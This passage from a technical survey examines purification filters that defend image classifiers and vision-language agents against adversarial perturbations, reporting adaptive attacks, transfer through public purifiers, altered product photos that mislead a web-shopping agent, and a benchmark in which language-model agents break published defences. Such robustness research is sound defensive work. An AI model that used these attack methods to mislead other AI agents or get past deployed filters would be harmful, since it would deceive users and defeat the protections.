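
If the filter is a neural network, a defender can train it against attacks instead of training the classifier. Early versions did this badly because their designers trained the filter to remove perturbations built against the classifier alone. The training included no attacks aimed at the filter itself.

In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put three such filters in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked the full pipeline. The filters often made the classifiers less robust than they had been with no filter. Measured by the sum of the changes, the attacked pictures were an average of 7.5 away from the clean ones before filtering and 18.7 after it, so the attacker had used the filter to amplify the changes.

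Retraining the filters on attacks against the whole pipeline helped considerably but did not remove the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a training method of their own, in which each step works as follows:

1. Perturb a clean picture so that, after filtering, the signals in one of the classifier's middle layers differ as much as possible from those of the clean picture.
2. Run the filter on the perturbed picture.
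3. Compute a loss that penalises both the remaining difference in the classifier's response and the pixel differences between the filtered and the clean picture.
4. Update the filter's weights, leaving the classifier's unchanged.

The pixel term keeps the filter from fitting one classifier too closely, so the defender can use it with others. The training attacks target a middle layer rather than the label, which is meant to prepare the filter for unfamiliar attacks.

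In 2024, Lin and colleagues took a similar approach in *Adversarial Training on Purification*. Their pipeline first damages the picture at random, for example by hiding parts of it or adding noise, and a generative network then restores it. They fine-tune that network with the classifier's loss on attacked pictures. The random damage is meant to stop the network from learning to undo only the attacks it has seen.

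ADBM, short for adversarial diffusion bridge model, applies the idea to diffusion purifiers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, start from a weakness in DiffPure. Its denoiser learned only from noisy clean pictures, so it treats whatever survives of a perturbation as part of the picture and preserves it. They fine-tune the denoiser on noisy attacked pictures, with the clean picture as the goal. If αₜ is the share parameter from DiffPure at time t, and T is the time at which the noising stops, a training picture is

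xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε + rₜ · δ, with rₜ = α_T(1 − αₜ) / (√αₜ · (1 − α_T)).

The factor rₜ sets how much of the attack δ is left. With α_T = 0.90, it is 0.95 at the start of the denoising, which is the whole attack at the scale of the noisy picture. It is 0.46 when αₜ has risen to 0.95, and zero at the end. Li and colleagues derived this particular schedule so that the purifier can run without knowing δ. The network's task is to predict

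ε + rₜ · δ / √(1 − αₜ),

which is everything in xₜ that does not come from the clean picture, measured in units of the noise. A standard diffusion model has the same task without the second term. Subtracting the prediction now removes the attack along with the noise. The perturbations for training come from raising a classifier's loss, as in adversarial training, but the classifier's weights stay fixed.

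Li and colleagues attacked both ADBM and DiffPure with 200 steps of PGD, using exact gradients and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in line with the better re-tests, and doubling the draws or the steps did not lower that figure. Averaged over several kinds of attack, ADBM was 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure, with similar clean accuracy. Li and colleagues also report that ADBM did much better than adversarially trained classifiers on kinds of attack that neither had trained on. The comparison with DiffPure is fair because both faced the same attack, but DiffPure lost far more accuracy under the stricter scoring of Kassis and colleagues, and ADBM might too.

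### Choosing which weights to train

All these methods are versions of one problem. With θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the filter's, the defender wants

min over θ, φ of E[ max over δ of L( f_θ(g_φ(x + δ)), y ) ].

Ordinary adversarial training uses no filter and adjusts the classifier's parameters, θ. Zhou's method and ADBM keep θ fixed and adjust the filter's parameters, φ. FARE adjusts the image encoder and keeps the language model frozen. The attacker's problem is the same in each case, and training the filter instead of the classifier does not make the defender's task easier, as the theory of filters implies.

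So far, training the classifier has given better results against the attack it trains on. The best classifier keeps 73.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, while DiffPure kept 45.8% and ADBM improved on DiffPure by a few points on average. But far more training went into the classifier, which learned from 300 million images, while Li's team fine-tuned an existing denoiser. The gap therefore does not prove that making the filter robust works less well than making the classifier robust.

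The choice between training the classifier and training a filter often depends on other practical considerations. A company that rents its classifier can train only a filter, and one filter can protect several classifiers. A robust classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, while a diffusion purifier adds many passes through a second network. Using both makes sense only if the defender trains or at least tests them together, because a filter can weaken a robust classifier, as CRDR did.

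## When the attacker does not know the filter or cannot respond to it

Most of the filters without a proof did much worse once the attacker knew how they worked. A company can keep its filter secret, so that an attacker has to discover or guess it. How much this helps depends on how many queries the attacker needs to discover the filter, and on how well an attack built on a guess works against the real one.

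### Querying a system with an unknown filter

A decision-based attack needs only the label that the system returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture that the system already mislabels and shrinks the alteration step by step while keeping the label wrong. The paper claimed that simple defences hinder decision-based attacks less than they hinder attacks that use gradients or probabilities.

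Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that even ordinary preprocessing badly hampers decision-based attacks. A standard attack of this kind fooled an ImageNet classifier with perturbations of average l2 length 3.7. When the system resized or compressed the image first, the average rose to 28.5. Running the attack longer and tuning it extensively did not solve the problem.

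The attacker submits many slightly different pictures and observes where the label changes. If the filter turns two of those pictures into the same output, the attacker learns nothing from the second query. Part of the attack's perturbation also goes into details that the filter discards.

A longer perturbation is not always easier to see, though. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks tested, needed an average perturbation length of 3.6 without a filter and 16.5 when the system shrank pictures from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 pixels by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest. The larger picture has about 21 times as many values, so the same change to every value makes the perturbation √21, or about 4.6, times as long, which accounts for the whole increase. The root-mean-square change per value was about 2.4 brightness steps in both cases, so by that measure the unknown filter did not make the attack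 any more visible.

Sitawarin and colleagues then let the attacker identify the filter first. Identifying a common filter often took only a few hundred queries, and the attacker could reuse the result for every later picture. In one test, the system cropped pictures from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 pixels. HopSkipJump needed changes to the pictures with an average length of 4.2 when it ignored the crop and 3.6 when it took the crop into account, the same as with no crop. The researchers report that attacks that take the filter into account generally regain their full strength, and that even the least efficient of these beat every attack that ignored the filter. An attacker who knows the filter may even benefit from it, as Gao and colleagues did with image scaling.

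Secrecy therefore adds little protection when the filter is standard and fixed. A filter that the company designed itself might take longer to identify, because the method is meant for commonly used steps. Random filters may also resist query-based attacks better. Sitawarin and his co-authors cite two earlier studies in which a small amount of random noise hindered every decision-based attack then known. When a picture is near the point where its label changes, a noisy system can give it different labels on different queries, so the attacker learns less from a single query.

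Queries also expose the attacker. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes that security systems log what users submit and can slow down or cut off a suspicious account. Under those conditions, an attack that needs thousands of queries per picture is much riskier than one that needs a few hundred queries once. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) calls adversarial training necessary but possibly insufficient against decision-based attacks, partly because these attacks take too many steps per picture for a defender to include them in training.

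### Building the attack on a public filter

An attacker who cannot send queries can build a perturbation on a public filter and hope that it also works on the secret one. Wang and colleagues measured how often it does in their 2026 study, which also tested robust image encoders. They put eight filters in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. The attacker knew the ResNet-50 but never used the filter under attack. Instead, the attacker ran PGD through a public diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, averaging over five random draws. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and the test used 500 pictures.

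The table shows how often the resulting pictures got a wrong label, next to the results of PGD on the classifier alone.

| Filter in the attacked system | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the public purifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Averaging over 5 × 5 pixels | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
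| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The study's headline figure of 80.4% is the average of the last column, including the row without a filter. The eight filters alone average 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for the attack that ignored filtering. At a budget of 8/255, the average including the unfiltered row was 98.8%. DiffPure looks excellent against an attacker who does not expect a purifier, but much worse against one who prepares for a different purifier. Switching at random between several of these filters would add little safety, because one perturbation fools the classifier behind most of them.

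An attack's success depends on which public filter the attacker uses to build it. Perturbations built through the 5 × 5 averaging filter succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang and his co-authors cite results like this to show that sharing a classifier is not enough to make attacks transfer. If it were, the choice of public filter would make no difference.

Because the attacker and defender share a classifier, the experiment models only a company that runs a public classifier behind a private filter. The study did not test the case where the attacker has to guess the classifier too. Its results for unfiltered classifiers suggest that this is hard. At the same budget, PGD attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time on average. The study's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, is too strong for a company that also hides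 its classifier.

Some of the attack successes in the table may also be errors that the filter would have caused without any attack. Wang and colleagues say they kept only pictures that every system labelled correctly before the attack, but they also list clean accuracies between 87.0% and 97.8% for the filtered systems. For DiffPure, such errors could explain at most about five percentage points of the 63.6%.

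### What the sensitivity maps measure

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues drew what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. For a filter, they added five random patterns of noise to a picture, each moving every value up or down by 16 brightness steps, and compared the filtered results with the filtered original. If the filter was random, they averaged ten runs. Each value in the picture then got one of three marks:

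- 0 if the filter's output never moved by more than 2 steps;
- −1 if the output always moved by more than that and in the same direction, whether the noise had gone up or down;
- +1 in all other cases, which are the values that an attacker may still be able to control.

They compared the filters' maps in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. The similarity was positive for every pair and high for many. They concluded that filters as different as JPEG and DiffPure leave overlapping parts of the picture that an attacker can exploit.

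Positive similarity is weak evidence that the filters have a common weakness, because unrelated maps can produce it. Suppose two filters each mark 80% of the values −1 and 20% +1, in places chosen independently at random. The marks agree on 68% of the values and differ on 32%, which gives a similarity of 0.36 although the maps share no pattern. The transfer rates are better evidence of a common weakness.

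The maps for classifiers avoid this problem because they record whether the gradient at each value is positive, negative or close to zero, so unrelated maps should have a similarity near zero. Pairs of ordinary networks had a similarity near zero. Adversarially trained networks had positive similarity to each other even when their architectures differed, which fits the earlier finding that their gradients follow the visible outlines of objects.

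### Transfer between adversarially trained models

Attacks transferred between adversarially trained classifiers much less often than between filters. Wang and his co-authors took four robust ImageNet networks with different architectures and attacked each with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. Direct attacks fooled the networks on 14.2% to 42.0% of the pictures. Attacks built on one of the other three networks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average and 13.6% at most. Keeping a robust classifier secret therefore adds to its protection at this budget. At 16/255, the average transfer rate rose to 37.2%.

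A defender would gain almost nothing by hiding whether a vision-language model uses FARE or SimCLIP, two robust image encoders. Perturbations built on FARE changed a correct answer into a wrong one on 11.6% of the pictures when the model used SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack on SimCLIP. Both methods adapt the same kind of CLIP encoder without labels, which may be why they share so many weaknesses. Attacks transferred between TeCoA, which trains with labels, and the other two about half as often as direct attacks succeeded.

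Wang and colleagues warn that better attacks could show that adversarially trained models, as a group, are vulnerable too. Their results do not yet show this for classifiers at small perturbation budgets.

### Filters for agents that read web pages

An AI shopping agent may read each web page as an image. A seller can alter a product photo to make the agent choose the wrong product, and if the agent runs on an openly available model, the seller can prepare the alteration using their own copy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested filters against this attack. The agent used the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and had to pick the requested product from five on each page.

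The attacker could change only the photo of one wrong product, by up to 64/255 per value. Such a change is visible, but two people who checked the altered photos identified the products at least as accurately as in clean ones. The attacker built several perturbations against the agent without a filter, designing some to survive the compression, rescaling, noise and blur that a photo may go through on the web. On 43 of 60 pages, at least one of these perturbations made the agent without a filter choose the attacker's product.

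Lin and colleagues' main diffusion filter was a version of Divide-and-Conquer shortened from 200 denoising steps to four. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the parts of the picture that the model attends to most. They ran the filter on overlapping tiles of the full-size page, because shrinking a picture to the diffusion model's input size makes small text unreadable. On photographs with text, shrinking lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 35.7 points, and tiling lowered it by 4.0.

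The table shows the agent's accuracy on attacked pages, first when the attacker did not know about the filter and then when the attacker included the filter in the search for an attack.

| Filter | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Filter unknown | Filter known |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16 brightness steps | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
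| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise on most of the page | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Most of the modest protection from JPEG and added noise depended on the attacker not knowing about them. With the fixed noise level or the four-step Divide-and-Conquer, accuracy fell by about as many points as with JPEG, but it started much higher and stayed above 50%. The version with more noise lost only about eight points, but its accuracy on clean pages was about two points lower.

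Lin and colleagues point out that the last column is an upper bound for the diffusion filters. The attack took 60 steps and averaged over two random draws per step. On 20 of the pages, they tripled the steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell by another 15 points with the fixed noise level but by only 2.5 with the four-step Divide-and-Conquer. Using eight draws per step hardly changed either result. They did not report these checks for the version with more noise, so 80.8% is the least certain figure in the column. With 60 pages, chance could also move any result by about ten points.

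An attacker may expect JPEG compression but not know its quality setting. The same researchers tested this on 126 photographs with text, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With JPEG at quality 20, the agent kept 66.9% accuracy against perturbations prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added a perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10. With JPEG at quality 50, close to the range the attacker had first prepared for, accuracy was below 48% in both cases. Part of JPEG's apparent strength at low quality therefore came from the attacker not having prepared for that setting.

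A filter can also fail because it relies on the attacked picture to choose its settings. SSNI estimates from each picture how much noise to add. On the altered product photos, its estimates were barely higher than for clean ones. Against an attacker who did not know the filter, the agent kept 56.7% accuracy with SSNI and 75.0% with a fixed noise level that had the same effect on accuracy on clean photos.

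### What a tailored attack costs

BaRT's designers counted the computation an attack requires as part of the defence. Attacking an unfamiliar defence also requires reading its code and adapting known methods to it, which has mostly been work for specialists. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents built on language models could do that work instead.

Their benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences, taken from researchers' own code or from other people's versions of it. It also has 24 defences that were rewritten as clean, readable exercises for a course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. The results date from March 2025:

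| Language model | Published defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% (11 of 51) | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% or 17% | 75% (18 of 24) |

The paper gives both figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published defences. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so an attacker can afford many failures.

Much of what protected the published defences was unrelated to their robustness. The best agent got only 31 of the 51 running in a form it could attack, and it often failed on the others because their code altered the input in complicated ways. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. These obstacles are likely to shrink as agents become better programmers, so scores from early 2025 are a poor guide to what later models can do.

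The test is limited evidence about secret filters. The agents had the defence's source code, which an outsider attacking a company's private filter would lack. Some of the defences also had published attacks that the models could have seen in training, although giving an agent the paper describing the attack did not help it much. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a success in the benchmark is not a definitive break, because they may have run a defence with poor settings.

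### Perturbations that protect pictures

Artists and people who post photographs of themselves sometimes use adversarial perturbations to protect their pictures. Anyone can train an existing image generator further on a few pictures so that it imitates a particular person or style. A protective perturbation is a slight change that the owner makes to the pictures before publishing them, so that a generator trained on them produces distorted results. Here the owner is the attacker, and the person who wants to copy the style or face applies the filter.

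Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, report that diffusion purification largely removes the protection earlier methods give. They cite an earlier benchmark that showed the same weakness across several ways of training the generator.

They also explain why a protective perturbation that resists purification is hard to make. Widely used generators such as Stable Diffusion first compress a picture with an encoder, which is easy to disturb, but the purifiers they studied work directly on the pixels without one. The purifier's weights are also fixed, so altered pictures cannot corrupt them, whereas a generator learns from the pictures it receives. A purifier adds only moderate noise, which leaves the picture's coarse structure in place, so the owner can influence only the fine detail.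 Purified copies of one picture also vary randomly by much more than the protected picture differs from the original.

Yang and his co-authors designed a perturbation that disturbs the purifier itself. In their tests, some of its effect persisted through common purification settings and made the generator's output easier to recognise as flawed. They describe the method as a stress test for purifiers, and say that it cannot cause the structural distortions that earlier perturbations produced when nobody filtered the pictures. It may therefore make copying harder or make it easier to spot, which is weaker protection than preventing it.

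### Who moves last

The order of moves matters. Suppose a perturbation can divide a total strength of 8 between two patterns, and the defender has two filters, each of which completely removes a different pattern. If the defender chooses a filter first and the attacker knows which one, the attacker puts all 8 into the pattern it leaves alone, and all of it gets through. If the attacker has to choose the perturbation first, the best plan is to put 4 into each pattern, so that 4 gets through whichever filter the defender uses. If the attacker put all 8 into one pattern, the defender could choose the filter that removes it, and nothing would get through.

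The same holds for any set of perturbations δ and filters g. If D(δ, g) is the damage that remains after filtering, then

max over δ of min over g of D(δ, g) ≤ min over g of max over δ of D(δ, g).

The left side is the damage when the defender chooses the filter last, and the right side is the damage when the attacker chooses the perturbation last. Each does at least as well by choosing last as by choosing first, and usually better.

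Keeping the filter secret removes the attacker's advantage, but it doesn't let the defender move last. In the example, if a company picks one of the two filters by a coin flip and tells nobody, the attacker gets 4 on average from either plan. Once the attacker learns the choice from a few queries, they get 8 again.

An artist cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded, or change the perturbation in them. Someone who wants to train on those copies can try several filters and keep the best result, or wait for a better purifier to appear, and needs to succeed only once. An artist can prepare for the purifiers that exist today, as Yang and his co-authors did, but not for those that come later.

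By contrast, a company that filters uploads to a classifier already has its filter running when the attacker prepares a picture, and an attacker who fails can change the picture and try again. The company acts last only on pictures that attackers can no longer change, such as those in an old collection.

In the web shop, a seller who learns about the filter can upload a new photo, the agent's developer can then replace the filter, and this can repeat. The new filter has to differ from the old one in what it lets through, because a perturbation made to pass one filter can also pass another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure stopped 94% of the perturbations made without any filter in mind, but only 36% of those made to pass a different purifier.
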